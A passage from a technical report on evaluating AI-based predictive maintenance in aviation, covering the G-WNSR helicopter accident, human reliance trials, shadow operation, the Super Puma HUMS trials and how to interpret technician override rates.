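The first recommendation was for research into more frequent data capture. The S-92A's system sampled its sensors in turn and spent most of the time processing, so each sensor supplied data for only about 2% of the cruise. EASA agreed at first and included the idea in a research project. In December 2025 it changed its mind, arguing that modern systems need only a few minutes for a full cycle and that the main obstacle is their need for steady flight. The AAIB rated this answer "Adequate".

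The second recommendation was for near real-time analysis, with results available to pilots at least before take-off and after landing. According to the AAIB, this would have given G-WNSR's crew at least two chances to abandon the flight. EASA's revised guidance of December 2024 permits such cockpit indications but does not require them. EASA and the helicopter manufacturers considered a requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive. They doubted that a system could be reliable enough to tell pilots in flight to land immediately, since an immediate landing can itself be dangerous. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately asked only for warnings on the ground. It rated the response "Not Adequate", and EASA plans no further action.

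The AAIB seems to have the better argument, because EASA's most detailed objection concerns warnings in flight. A false alarm on an offshore platform would still be expensive, since it could strand a helicopter far from its engineers. But without a warning there, the only check may be the one at the base, which can come too late. The operator of G-WNSR allowed at most five flying hours between downloads, compared with 25 in the UK guidance, yet the bearing failed about four flying hours after the first high reading.

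### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice or treat the lack of an alert as proof that a component is healthy, and they under-rely on it when they dismiss correct advice. G-WNSR is mostly a case of under-reliance, because two engineers attributed a correct reading to a software fault. The green indications in the main program may have made that explanation seem more plausible.

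An example of over-reliance comes from research on Super Puma helicopters, described in the UK CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012). The existing HUMS, which compared vibration measures with alert limits, raised alerts after a brief spike in the readings from an accessory gearbox. The readings returned to normal, but the operator still replaced the gearbox, which might have lasted until its scheduled change two months later. On another helicopter, a short circuit in a sensor cable led to pointless work on the tail rotor.

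These cases show that both errors happen, but not how often. The few tests with maintenance staff didn't measure this either. Jo measured how quickly ten technicians could find a task, and De Silva and colleagues questioned nine practitioners to learn what they knew about alarms. An operator therefore needs a trial to find out how often its own staff would follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one.

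### A trial with three comparisons

The helicopter operator with the gearbox system could recruit 20 of its licensed engineers and analysts, with the mix of experience found on a normal shift. It would prepare two sets of 20 cases from recordings of gearboxes whose true condition is known. Half the participants would use the system only for the second set, and the other half would use it only for the first. Nobody would see a case twice, and because each set is judged both with and without the system, a difference in difficulty between the sets would not favor either condition. The third comparison would use the system's own output on the same 40 cases, which requires no participants.

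The advice has to be wrong often enough for the trial to measure how people respond to errors. In this example it is wrong in four cases of each set, a much higher share than the operator would accept in service. Some of these cases should be faults without an alert and others false alarms. Where possible, the errors should be ones the system makes in practice, since invented errors may be too easy to spot.

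In the cases with the system, participants first examine the basic data and record a judgement and how sure they are of it. They then see the system's advice and make a final decision. Recording the first judgement makes it possible to tell whether a participant who agrees with the system was persuaded by it or already held the same opinion.

The 20 participants make 400 decisions with the system. The invented results might look like this:

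| | Advice right (320 decisions) | Advice wrong (80 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement right | 240 | 60 |
| Right first judgement, then changed to wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong first judgement, then changed to right | 60 | 0 |
| Final decision right | 300 | 36 |

Participants were right 75% of the time (300 of 400) before seeing the system's advice, and the system alone was right 80% of the time. On these totals, people and system together did better than either alone, at 84% (336 of 400).

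The separate columns are less reassuring because they show that bad advice lowered accuracy from 75% to 45%, although good advice raised it from 75% to 94%. Of the 60 decisions that participants got right before seeing bad advice, 24 became wrong, an over-reliance rate of 40%. Of the 80 decisions they got wrong before seeing good advice, 20 stayed wrong, an under-reliance rate of 25%.

These results also show how good the advice has to be. If good advice raises accuracy by a and bad advice lowers it by b, the system helps on average as long as the share of bad advice is below

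a / (a + b).

Here a is about 19 percentage points and b is 30, so the limit is about 38%. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they are not, so the operator should repeat it for faulty gearboxes alone. A system that prevents many needless removals but leads engineers to skip a few necessary ones could look good in the overall figures and still be dangerous.

The wrong-advice column depends on only eight cases, however many people judge them. If one of the eight has a confusing chart, it can account for much of the over-reliance. The operator should look at the results for each case and, if it can, add more cases before adding more participants.

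Recording a first judgement also changes behaviour, because it forces people to think before they see the advice. If engineers will see the advice immediately in service, some trial cases should show it immediately too. Comparing the two arrangements shows whether recording a first judgement reduces errors. If it does, the operator may want to keep it in daily use.

### Time pressure and the whole task

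Participants in a quiet room with one case on the screen will probably do better than engineers at the end of a shift. Some sessions should therefore include a departure deadline, other work to finish and interruptions. The operator can then compare error rates with and without these pressures. G-WNSR's engineers worked in a hangar that the AAIB found spacious, calm and well organised, so the operator should not assume that errors happen only in chaotic workplaces.

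The trial also has to continue until the participant releases the aircraft or refuses to. Engineer A reacted well at first. He noticed the red line, suspected a high reading and asked for help. If a trial had ended there, he might have scored well. He made the decisive mistake hours later when he signed the paperwork. A realistic session would put the chart at the start and the release at the end, with an hour or two of ordinary maintenance in between.

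Participants should use the real software as they naturally would, without a supervisor reminding them of the approved method. In a trial like this, someone would probably have dragged the mouse the wrong way, and the operator could have reported the fault before it mattered. Observers should record failed searches, abandoned screens and requests for help as well as the final decisions.

People may still behave differently in the trial than in service. Participants who meet several errors in one afternoon will check the advice more carefully than someone who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row, so the trial is more likely to underestimate over-reliance than to overestimate it. A few seeded cases spread over later weeks of normal work give a better idea of how people behave once they are used to the system.

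### When is a technician's review independent?

Suppliers often describe a technician's review as the safeguard against a model's mistakes, and EASA's proposed exemption from qualification depends on such a review being independent. An operator can test the review's independence by asking what the reviewer can see, how much time they have and what they can do about a problem.

An independent reviewer needs information that does not depend on the output under review. Two engineers looking at the same misleading chart can make the same mistake, as Engineers A and B did. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if half of the first reviewer's misses occur because the display hides the fault, and the second reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the others, 5.5% get past both, so the second reviewer only roughly halves the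 number of missed faults.

For the gearbox system, the reviewer would need the underlying vibration data, the oil-debris readings and a way to check that the sensors were working. If these disagree or remain unclear, someone has to open the gearbox or inspect it with a borescope. The reviewer should also reach a conclusion before hearing the system's or a colleague's. For a language-model assistant, the reviewer would find the task in the approved manual, because rereading the assistant's summary cannot reveal a missing warning.

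Reviewers also need enough time before the aircraft leaves, because a review that normally finishes after take-off can improve the programme but cannot protect the next flight. G-WNSR's operator had a second review by specialists in another country, who looked at the data separately and found the high readings. But the data went to them overnight for review the next morning, and when they called Aberdeen, the helicopter had been on the platform for more than four hours.

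Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground without first proving a fault. Engineer A did not have to sign the release, but nothing in the software stopped him from signing while the strange chart was unexplained. A simple rule would prevent anyone from releasing an aircraft with an open anomaly until a named person has recorded an explanation and the evidence for it. "Software glitch" would count as an explanation only if someone had demonstrated it, for example by opening the same data on another computer.

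After the accident, the operator introduced a check by a second licensed engineer before release, which solves the timing problem. The check is independent only if the second engineer reviews the data from scratch. An operator can test this by including some cases in which the first engineer has reached the wrong conclusion. If the second engineer nearly always agrees with those conclusions, the check adds little besides a second signature.

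None of this helps if staff examine only the system's alerts, so an operator that relies on human review also needs staff to examine a regular sample of components without an alert.

### Shadow operation and phased introduction

A joint trial with recorded cases cannot reproduce months of live data, so the operator next runs the system in shadow operation. The operator hides the system's output from the staff who decide on maintenance and stores it with the time and software version, so that nobody can later revise a prediction in hindsight. The operator then compares the stored output with what the existing maintenance programme found.

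Shadow operation is good for revealing false alarms, missing data and workload, but usually poor for measuring detection. Suppose the operator's 12 helicopters each fly 800 hours a year, and one bearing starts to spall every 20,000 flight hours on average. The fleet would then have about 0.5 such faults a year, with a 62% chance of having none. A year without a missed detection would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the system can detect spalling. That evidence has to come from the recorded and seeded cases.

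The separation also creates a safety problem. If the hidden system shows a reading ten times its limit, the operator cannot let the helicopter fly just to avoid affecting the trial. A named engineer who does not release aircraft should see the shadow alerts and pass on any that cross a level agreed in advance. The operator records each intervention. The operator can still score the alert if an inspection reveals the gearbox's condition, but will never know what would have happened without the system.

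After shadow operation, the system can begin to advise a small part of the fleet while all inspections continue. The operator might write down conditions like these, again with invented figures:

| Phase | Start when | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The system has passed the recorded cases and the version is frozen | 3,000 flying hours are complete, false alarms are within the limit and staff can account for all missing data | A confirmed fault within scope had no alert, or a data outage went unnoticed |
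| Advice on three helicopters | Staff have passed the joint trial and know how to deal with an open alert | Staff have cleared every alert before release for three months and have handled the seeded cases correctly | An aircraft flies with an unexamined alert, or staff skip an existing inspection because there is no alert |
| Advice on the whole fleet | Each base has trained staff and cover for nights and weekends | The operator has enough evidence to apply for maintenance credit, if it wants it | Any earlier stop condition occurs, or alerts arrive faster than staff can examine them |

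One missed detection should stop the phase because real faults are so rare that an operator may not see another for years. The system may still be usable, so the operator investigates whether the model, a sensor or the way people used the output caused the miss, and decides how much of the test to repeat. The operator should not relax a condition after seeing the results, even if they nearly meet it.

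European certification guidance for helicopter vibration monitoring includes a period called controlled service introduction. Under this guidance, as quoted by the AAIB, the manufacturer should assess the workload from false alerts before the period ends. An operator should also make its own assessment, because the number of alerts its staff can examine depends on its shifts and bases. Once routine use begins, the operator can also learn from technicians' overrides, but it needs the results of the joint trial to interpret them.

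### The CAA trial on Super Pumas

The most detailed public account of such an introduction is the CAA's report on the Super Puma trials. A near miss in 2002 led to the trials. Engineers removed a Super Puma's main gearbox after a warning of metal particles in the oil, and found a large crack in a gear called the bevel pinion. The warning was lucky, because this kind of crack normally releases no debris and the particles had come from a secondary crack. Several vibration measures had been changing, but none looked extreme on its own, and the HUMS had not raised an alert.

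GE Aviation, then called Smiths Aerospace, developed a machine-learning system to find such combinations. For each part of the drive system, a model learned from historical data how the vibration measures normally vary together across the fleet. The training data contained unknown faults and bad sensors, so the software removed the groups of readings that seemed least typical before defining what was normal. When the cracked pinion's data was replayed, the system gave a clear alert about 40 hours before the gearbox came off. This is encouraging, but the developers knew about the case from the start, and it was one of their main reasons for building the system.

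Bristow Helicopters, which had 15 helicopters of this type in its European fleet when the programme started, then tried the system in service. Data went from Aberdeen to GE's server every night. The first trial ran for six months in 2006. GE rebuilt the models before the second trial, which ran for most of 2008.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the machine-learning system | 1,484 | 1,509 |
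| Alerts from the existing HUMS | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Flying hours per machine-learning alert | 6.7 | 7.4 |

The existing HUMS had gained a filter before the second trial, so its users may have seen fewer than the 1,749 alerts in the table, which were counted before filtering. In the first trial, the new system produced about eight alerts a day across the fleet, mostly from a few aircraft with persistent problems. GE later calculated that a stricter alert level would have cut the second trial's total to 587 while still flagging 14 of 15 example cases. But GE had already seen the data it used for this calculation, and nobody knows what else the stricter level might have missed.

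The CAA report describes two sets of 15 example cases, one for each trial. The second set includes three cases from 2007, between the trials, when Bristow was still using the system.

| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Problem indicated only by the machine-learning system | 6 | 1 |
| Problem indicated by both systems | 4 | 9 |
| Problem indicated only by the existing HUMS | 1 | 0 |
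| False or premature machine-learning alert | 2 | 1 |
| Unusual data with no known cause | 2 | 4 |

These examples were selected, so they do not give a detection rate. Of the seven problems that only the new system indicated, five were faults in the HUMS's own sensors, wiring or electronics, and two were possible gearbox faults that nobody confirmed. Finding the HUMS faults is still useful because a broken sensor can hide a mechanical fault.

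Bristow could not obtain any strip reports on the components it rejected because of unusual vibration or metal in the oil. GE therefore counted an indication as correct if Bristow decided maintenance was necessary or if the readings returned to normal afterwards. The first criterion is circular when the alert influenced the decision. The second is also weak evidence, because work on a gearbox can disturb a sensor and change the readings without fixing a fault.

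Inspections of the aircraft confirmed some mechanical problems, including a worn bearing mount at a main gearbox input and worn bearings in a tail rotor. The existing HUMS had also raised alerts about these problems, and it had indicated damage to three tail rotor hinge bearings that the new system missed. GE thought noisy training data or a lack of sensitivity to changes in a single measure might have caused the misses, and it added models to address this before the second trial.

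Bristow's staff could see the alerts during the trials, and in 2006 they rejected an accessory gearbox on the combined indications of both systems, so the trials were not pure shadow operation. In 2008 GE's analysts also screened the alerts, consulted Bristow's maintenance records and sent a daily report of what to follow up. This reduced Bristow's workload, but the second trial therefore tested the software together with GE's experts, and an operator that bought only the software could not expect the same results.

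The CAA concluded that the system was "both effective and practical" and recommended its use on North Sea helicopters, with a controlled service introduction to validate its performance. The evidence supports this as long as the alerts supplement existing checks. In about 21,000 flying hours, the new system found many sensor problems, often gave earlier or clearer indications than the old one, and did not overwhelm the operator. But GE evaluated its own product, and without strip reports the trials cannot show what share of gearbox faults the system would catch, so they would not justify removing an inspection.

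### What 600,000 flights leave open

Safran's FleetLife, the landing-gear service announced in 2026, has much more experience behind it, with more than 600,000 flights. Military & Aerospace Electronics' report of the launch gives no counts of alerts or missed faults and no figures for reduced delays.

A large number of flights shows that a company can collect and process the data, and it provides many examples of healthy landing gear, but it doesn't show how many faults the system had a chance to find. If 600,000 flights included only ten confirmed faults of a certain kind, only those ten cases would show how well the system detects that fault. The Super Puma trials covered far less flying, but the CAA reported how many alerts there were, which fault the system missed and which evidence was never available.

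FleetLife's customers French Bee and Air Caraïbes could ask Safran for the same information. They would need to know how many faults the strip reports confirmed, how many of those the service flagged in time, and whether the airlines acted on the alerts during the test. Since Safran's specialists will examine the data and send recommendations, a joint trial should include them. It could start by placing a seeded case in Safran's data late on a Friday and measuring the time until someone at the airline decides whether the aircraft may fly.

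## What does the rate of technician overrides reveal?

Once a system is in routine use, the operator no longer knows the right answer to each case in advance and may wait months for a workshop to find it. Technicians respond to recommendations every day, so their overrides are some of the earliest evidence about the system, but overrides are easy to misread. If technicians override one recommendation in five, the model may be poor, but they may also distrust a good model or lack the parts to follow its recommendations.

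### What to count

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations on which a qualified person has decided. Rejections and material changes both count as overrides. If the system recommends replacing a pump and the technician only cleans its filter, that is a material change. Correcting a typing error in the work order is not. Other responses need their own rules:

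| Response | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The technician waits for three more flights | Open until the recommendation's deadline; a material change if the delay goes past it |
| Ignored alert | The deadline passes without a response | Expired, not overridden, because nobody made a decision |
| Action without an alert | A technician finds and repairs a leak that the system did not flag | Outside the override rate; count per 1,000 flights |

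United Airlines presented a similar scheme in PHM Society's *Predictive Maintenance In Aviation Panel* (2023). End users who review an alert can accept it, reject it or mark it for another look.

In an invented example, an airline's northern base receives 240 recommendations in four weeks. Technicians accept 160, reject 26 and materially change 14. Another 25 are still open and 15 have expired. The override rate is the 40 rejections and changes divided by the 200 decided recommendations, or 20%. Dividing by all 240 recommendations would give 17%, and counting everything except acceptance as an override would give 33%. Two sites can therefore report very different rates for the same behaviour. The operator should also count one decision per fault, because if the system repeats an alert after every flight, a single disagreement could become ten overrides.

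Manufacturers may use other measures. *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management* (2025), by the Boeing engineers Sindewald, Latini and Rice, defines the utilisation rate as the number of alerts that operators act on per flight cycle. A system might raise 10 alerts per 1,000 flights, of which technicians act on 6. If an improved version raises 6 and they act on 5, utilisation falls, although the share of alerts that lead to action rises from 60% to 83%.

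The operator also has to count the actions technicians take without an alert, because a system that never raised an alert would have no overrides, however many faults it missed.

### Linking a recommendation to the later work

To judge an override, the operator has to know what the technician did instead and what condition the component was in. Software often does not record the link between a system's output and a person's later action, as Young (2026) points out in *Adoption Telemetry*, a paper on measuring how organisations use AI. According to the DoD Inspector General (2022), US military officials said they lacked a standard way to tell which parts staff had removed because of a forecast, and that this was an obstacle to predictive maintenance. The Air Force counted such removals each month, but those counts do not show how many forecasts staff rejected.

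For each recommendation, the log should contain:

- an identifying number, the aircraft and the component's serial number
- the model version, the alert level and the data on the technician's screen
- the deadline, and the times at which the system issued the recommendation and someone opened it and decided
- the decision and the reason for it, with the site, shift and role of the person who decided
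- the work the technician did instead, with its work order number
- whether parts, tools and staff were available
- any later finding about the component's condition.

Technicians should not have to type most of this. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for recording doctors' overrides, warns that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation is too much for someone who handles dozens an hour. It proposes answers of one or two clicks and an automatic link to the doctor's next action on the same patient. It also advises building the recording in from the start, since nobody can reconstruct later what a doctor saw. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar complaint from maintenance staff at one site, who said that documenting predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent work.

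### Who was right?

Suppose later inspections and strip reports have settled whether each of the northern base's 200 recommendations was right:

| | Advice right (165) | Advice wrong (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (160) | 155 | 5 |
| Overridden (40) | 10 | 30 |

The technicians caught 30 of the 35 wrong recommendations and rejected only 10 of the 165 correct ones. Technicians at the airline's southern base, which uses the same model, also overrode 40 of 200 recommendations, but only 5 of those overrides caught a mistake and the other 35 rejected correct recommendations. They would have done slightly better by overriding one recommendation in five at random, which would have caught about 7 of the 35 mistakes.

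Both bases report an override rate of 20%, but override accuracy, the share of overrides that were right, is 75% in the north and 12.5% in the south. Young notes that researchers who study organisations use the two measures together as indicators of whether people trust a system to the right degree.

### Reasons behind an override

Technicians sometimes have information that the model lacks. Sindewald and colleagues describe alerts that looked for signs of a tearing seal in a Boeing 737 MAX valve, which helps control the temperature of air taken from the engines. The supplier then modified the valve to prevent the tears, so the alerts are obsolete on modified valves. Boeing is suppressing them for airlines that have reported the modification. An airline that fitted the modified valve but did not report it might still receive the alerts, and its technicians would be right to reject them.

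Poor advice can also make technicians distrust a system even after the advice improves. Navy officials told GAO that in a shipboard trial of predictive maintenance, the crew did not act on the system's prompts, partly because some algorithms were wrong. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the prompts more often. Because the Navy made both changes at once, the trials do not show how much of the improvement came from better advice and how much from greater trust.

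A technician may also agree with a recommendation but be unable to follow it. When GAO visited, Air Force officials said they had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker aircraft. If staff record such cases as rejections, the supplier may try to fix the model when the operator actually needs to buy parts. Sindewald and colleagues warn that parts shortages and gaps in the data can make an alert look worse than it is.

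Some people override a system to test it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a replacement alert to see whether the prediction comes true. This is a sensible experiment if the pump can fail harmlessly. For a part whose failure could kill people, the experiment would need the same approval as any other delayed replacement, with a time limit and extra inspections.

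### When the rate falls

Managers may welcome a falling override rate as a sign that the model is improving or that staff have learned to trust it. Suppose the northern base's rate drops from 20% to 10%. Two explanations would look like this:

| 200 decisions | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Override accuracy | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35 | 40 | 75% | 5 |
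| Better model | 16 | 20 | 70% | 2 |
| Less scrutiny | 35 | 20 | 75% | 20 |

If technicians have stopped examining the advice, they now accept four times as many wrong recommendations as before. Young calls this rubber-stamping and notes that a measure based only on use would give it the best score, because people complete a lot of work with few objections. The operator can't detect the problem from override accuracy either, since it is slightly lower when the model has improved than when technicians scrutinize the advice less. The operator has to look at accepted recommendations, and can also check how long technicians spent on each one and whether they opened the underlying data.

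Retraining can also cause a misleading fall in the override rate. In *Predictive Maintenance Tool for Non-Intrusive Inspection Systems* (2021), which concerns X-ray inspection machines, specialists accept each alert or label it a false alarm, and the label feeds into retraining. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (2026) describes a system that uses engineers' corrections in a similar way. Such feedback improves a model only if it is correct. At the southern base, technicians rejected good advice in 35 of 40 overrides. A model that learned from those overrides would raise fewer alerts about real faults, and the override rate would fall because technicians no longer saw the alerts they used to reject. An operator should therefore confirm the component's condition before using an override as a training label.

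### A control chart for overrides

Override rates vary from week to week by chance. A control chart plots each week's rate between two limits that chance alone should rarely cross. If the baseline rate is p and technicians make n decisions a week, the usual limits lie three standard deviations from the baseline:

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

With a baseline of 20% and 50 recommendations a week, this gives

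0.20 ± 3 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50) = 0.20 ± 0.17,

or limits of about 3% and 37%. The operator would investigate any week with fewer than 2 overrides or more than 18. If nothing has changed and the decisions are independent, such a week occurs about once in seven years.

An override rate above the upper limit may follow a faulty sensor, a new model version, a parts shortage or a widely known false alarm. A rate below the lower limit may mean that the recommendations are good, but it may also mean that technicians have stopped checking them, or that they reject them by telephone and nobody records it. Crossing either limit should therefore trigger an investigation, not an automatic change to the model.

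The weekly chart is slow to detect moderate changes, especially downward ones. If the true override rate rises to 30%, it takes about 7 weeks on average to cross the upper limit, while a fall to 10% takes about 30 weeks to cross the lower one. Combining four weeks gives 200 decisions and narrower limits of 11.5% and 28.5%. A fall to 10% then has about an 80% chance of crossing the lower limit in the first four-week period, compared with 13% over four weeks on the weekly chart. An operator could use a weekly chart for sudden changes and a four-weekly chart for gradual ones.

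The baseline must come from a period when the operator knows how good the decisions were. If the southern base used its own 20% override rate as the baseline, the chart would look stable while technicians kept rejecting good advice.

The overall override rate can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose 40 of the 50 weekly recommendations concern filters and 10 concern bearings, and technicians override 20% of each. Later they override 2 of the 40 filter recommendations and 8 of the 10 bearing recommendations. The total is still 10 out of 50, although technicians now reject most of the advice on the more dangerous component. Splitting the rate by fault type would show this. Splitting it by site and shift can reveal other causes of overrides, such as a parts store that closes at night.

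Small groups need longer periods because, with a 20% baseline and 36 or fewer decisions, the lower limit is zero or below, so even no overrides at all could not trigger an investigation. More charts also mean more false signals. Twenty independent weekly charts with this false-signal rate would together produce a false signal roughly every four or five months. If several recommendations concern the same aircraft, the decisions are not independent, and the formula will understate chance variation.

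### What hospitals have found

The best-studied overrides are those of doctors who dismiss computer warnings. A 2024 review by Felisberto and colleagues pooled studies of clinical decision support and found an override rate near 90%. Young, who cites the review, adds that individual results ranged from 49% to 96%. Young does not use the pooled figure as a base rate for AI that does delegated work, because it measures how often people dismiss warnings that interrupt them, not how often they reverse the AI's work.

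Studies of individual hospitals show that the override rate is a poor measure of decision quality. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and considered 68.2% appropriate. Some of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp drop in blood pressure. Because the sample covered only the most frequent overriders, the result may not apply to their colleagues.

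*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings of very severe interactions. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. This suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable, although pharmacists might not have recommended a change every time an override was inappropriate. Nearly half of the warnings concerned one combination of two kinds of anticoagulant, so changing the rule for that combination could have greatly changed the overall override rate.

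Users may follow a system's advice even when their response is recorded as an override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings, or 92.2%. But in 33% of the overrides the doctors said they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they all did so and the hospital counted this as following the advice, its override rate would be about 37%.

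These hospital rates are not a benchmark for maintenance, so an airline with a 60% override rate should not take comfort from the 90% in hospitals. A doctor can often dismiss a warning with a click, and many warnings concern a risk the doctor already knows about and can manage. A maintenance recommendation is usually for work on a particular component, often after an analyst has examined the data, and an inspection can sometimes confirm whether the fault exists.

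No airline, manufacturer or armed force appears to have published an override rate for maintenance recommendations. Boeing says it tracks how customers respond to its alerts and adjusts the alerts to their preferences, but gives no figures. Sindewald and colleagues leave quantitative results to future work. An operator therefore has to establish its own baseline.

### Reason codes, blind review and seeded cases

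A short list of reason codes can separate overrides that need different responses:

| Reason code | What the operator should check |
|---|---|
| Inspection found no damage | Whether the inspection could have found this fault |
| Already repaired, or duplicate alert | Whether maintenance records reach the system in time |
| Wrong part or configuration | The fleet database, and other aircraft with the same part |
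| Data look faulty | The sensor and its wiring, before the aircraft flies |
| No part, tool or time | Stores and staffing |
| Disagree with the diagnosis | The case itself, through an independent review |
| Monitoring until a stated date | Whether someone carried out the monitoring |

The last code requires a date because "will monitor" doesn't commit anyone to anything without one. Overriding should also take no more effort than accepting. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a written paragraph, tired technicians have a reason to accept. The operator can even out the effort by also asking for a reason for some acceptances.

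Reason codes record what people believed, which may be wrong. The two engineers who saw the G-WNSR helicopter's bearing readings would probably have chosen "data look faulty" in good faith. The operator therefore needs someone to review a sample of decisions using the data and manuals available at the time, without seeing the recommendation, the technician's decision or any later finding. The sample should include some components without alerts, so that the reviewer cannot assume every case had one.

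The sample must also include accepted recommendations. The Harvard researchers and the hospital pharmacists judged only overrides, so their results do not show how often prescribers accepted bad advice. Suppose the northern base's override rate has fallen to 10%, and the base reviews all 20 overrides and 45 of the 180 acceptances. If 5 of those 45 recommendations were wrong, it would estimate that 20 of the 180 were wrong, which matches the "less scrutiny" row in the earlier table. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 10 to 40, but even 10 would be twice as many as before.

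*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who look for patterns across many decisions and change the system or the way people work. A technician who overrides an alert is in the first group, and a blind reviewer is in the second. At an airline, the reviewer also needs a quick way to contact the hangar. If a reviewer thinks a technician wrongly rejected an alert on an aircraft that is still in service, someone must decide within hours whether to ground it.

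Seeded cases test more directly how carefully technicians check recommendations. If technicians accept more of the deliberately wrong recommendations while the override rate falls, they are probably checking less. But a fictitious recommendation must never lead to work on a real aircraft or appear in its maintenance record. The safest arrangement is a copy of the software with its own database and no connection to work orders, parts ordering or release documents. The copy should look the same as the live system and tell technicians that a case was an exercise as soon as they submit a decision, before they walk to an aircraft.

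Before the first exercise, the operator should try to create a live work order from a seeded case and confirm that the software blocks it. Nobody should use a seeded case to replace or delay a real alert. Staff should be told that exercises take place, but not when, and that they should treat every case as real until the screen shows that it is seeded.

### Should there be a target?

Sindewald and colleagues want every alert in service to meet minimum requirements for effectiveness and use, after an initial period in which operators get to know it. They use high rejection and expiry rates to find the alerts that need closer study, and warn that keeping obsolete alerts leads to fatigue and distrust. A good reason for such requirements is that they make the people who maintain the alerts responsible for improving them. But an alert that technicians accept without thinking will also pass, so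 some often accepted alerts need the same close study.

A target for technicians is much riskier. Suppose management tells the northern base to reduce its override rate from 20% to 15%. The base could meet the target without making better decisions by letting 12 recommendations expire instead of rejecting them, which would leave 28 overrides in 188 decisions, or 14.9%. Technicians might also replace sound parts to avoid an argument, or hesitate to question a message that a component is healthy. A minimum override rate, meant to prove that people are checking, would be no better, because technicians could meet it by rejecting advice that hardly matters. Young expects such measures to degrade once organisations turn them into targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it, and a technician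 who must answer to management for each rejection is close to that position.

The case against targets for technicians seems stronger. Management can use the control limits to decide when to investigate, and set targets for things it controls, such as how many recommendations expire unread or wait for a part. Young would report results only for groups, because scoring individuals turns the measure into surveillance and makes people less honest. But in safety-critical work, an operator cannot ignore a technician who repeatedly accepts dangerous advice in seeded cases. It can respond with training and keep the results out of pay and performance reviews, so that technicians have no reason to hide an override.

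## What can failures, removals and workshop findings show about a system in use?

An override records what a technician believed about a recommendation. Often no one can tell whether the component was faulty until it fails in service or a workshop opens it. The FAA's guidance on aircraft health monitoring singles out two such findings. In the first, maintenance staff confirm a fault that the system did not detect, although its certification covers it. In the second, the system reports a fault that workshop testing does not confirm.

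### Who has to report what

The FAA asks only operators that do not need a continuing analysis and surveillance system (CASS) to report these events to the design approval holder and the FAA. Airlines must have a CASS, a process for checking whether the maintenance programme works and correcting its weaknesses. The guidance says health monitoring should connect to the CASS but does not list the events an airline should enter.

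Suppose an airline technician finds a worn-out brake that the AI system had shown as healthy. The airline enters the finding in its Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System (CASS), along with the sensor data, the model version and the alert level, and an analyst looks for the same pattern on other aircraft. If the sensor sticks in cold weather, the airline might bring back the manual check in winter and keep counting missed faults to see whether they stop. The FAA also expects operators to revise their training in response to CASS findings.

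Other reporting duties depend on how dangerous an event was, not on whether the system was right. US airlines must send the FAA service difficulty reports about listed kinds of failure, and about any other defect they think may endanger an aircraft, within 96 hours of the end of each daily reporting period. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives staff 72 hours to report an occurrence that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and their organisation another 72 hours to inform the authority. A crack that an image tool missed and a technician found the next morning may not have to be reported under either rule, and a false alarm rarely will. An operator that collects only what the law requires would lose most of the evidence about its system.

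Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A power company that used such a system would have to tell the provider about an incident. These duties will matter in practice once the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply, but airlines will continue to report under aviation law.

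### When the workshop finds no fault

Besides a false alarm or an intermittent fault, a no-fault-found result can mean that the fault lies in the wiring next to the part. An operator that tracks serial numbers can often narrow this down by watching what happens after the replacement:

| What happens next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The part goes to another aircraft and triggers the same alert there | A real fault that the workshop test did not reproduce |
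| The alert returns on the original aircraft with a new part | A fault in the wiring, the sensor or a neighbouring component |
| The alert stops, and the part works normally elsewhere | A false alarm, or a loose connection that the replacement cured |

Suppose workshops return 50 parts with no fault found, and 9 of them cause the same complaint again within 500 flight hours. If only about 2 in 50 ordinary parts cause that complaint in the same period, around 7 of the 50 probably had real faults that the workshop test missed. The airline should then improve the test before the supplier makes the model less sensitive.

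An airline that changes brakes before they reach the manufacturer's alert level sends the workshop many that are still within limits, so it should record these early removals as a separate category. To judge the alerts that led to them, the airline should compare the system's wear estimates with the workshop's measurements.

### What a removed part cannot show

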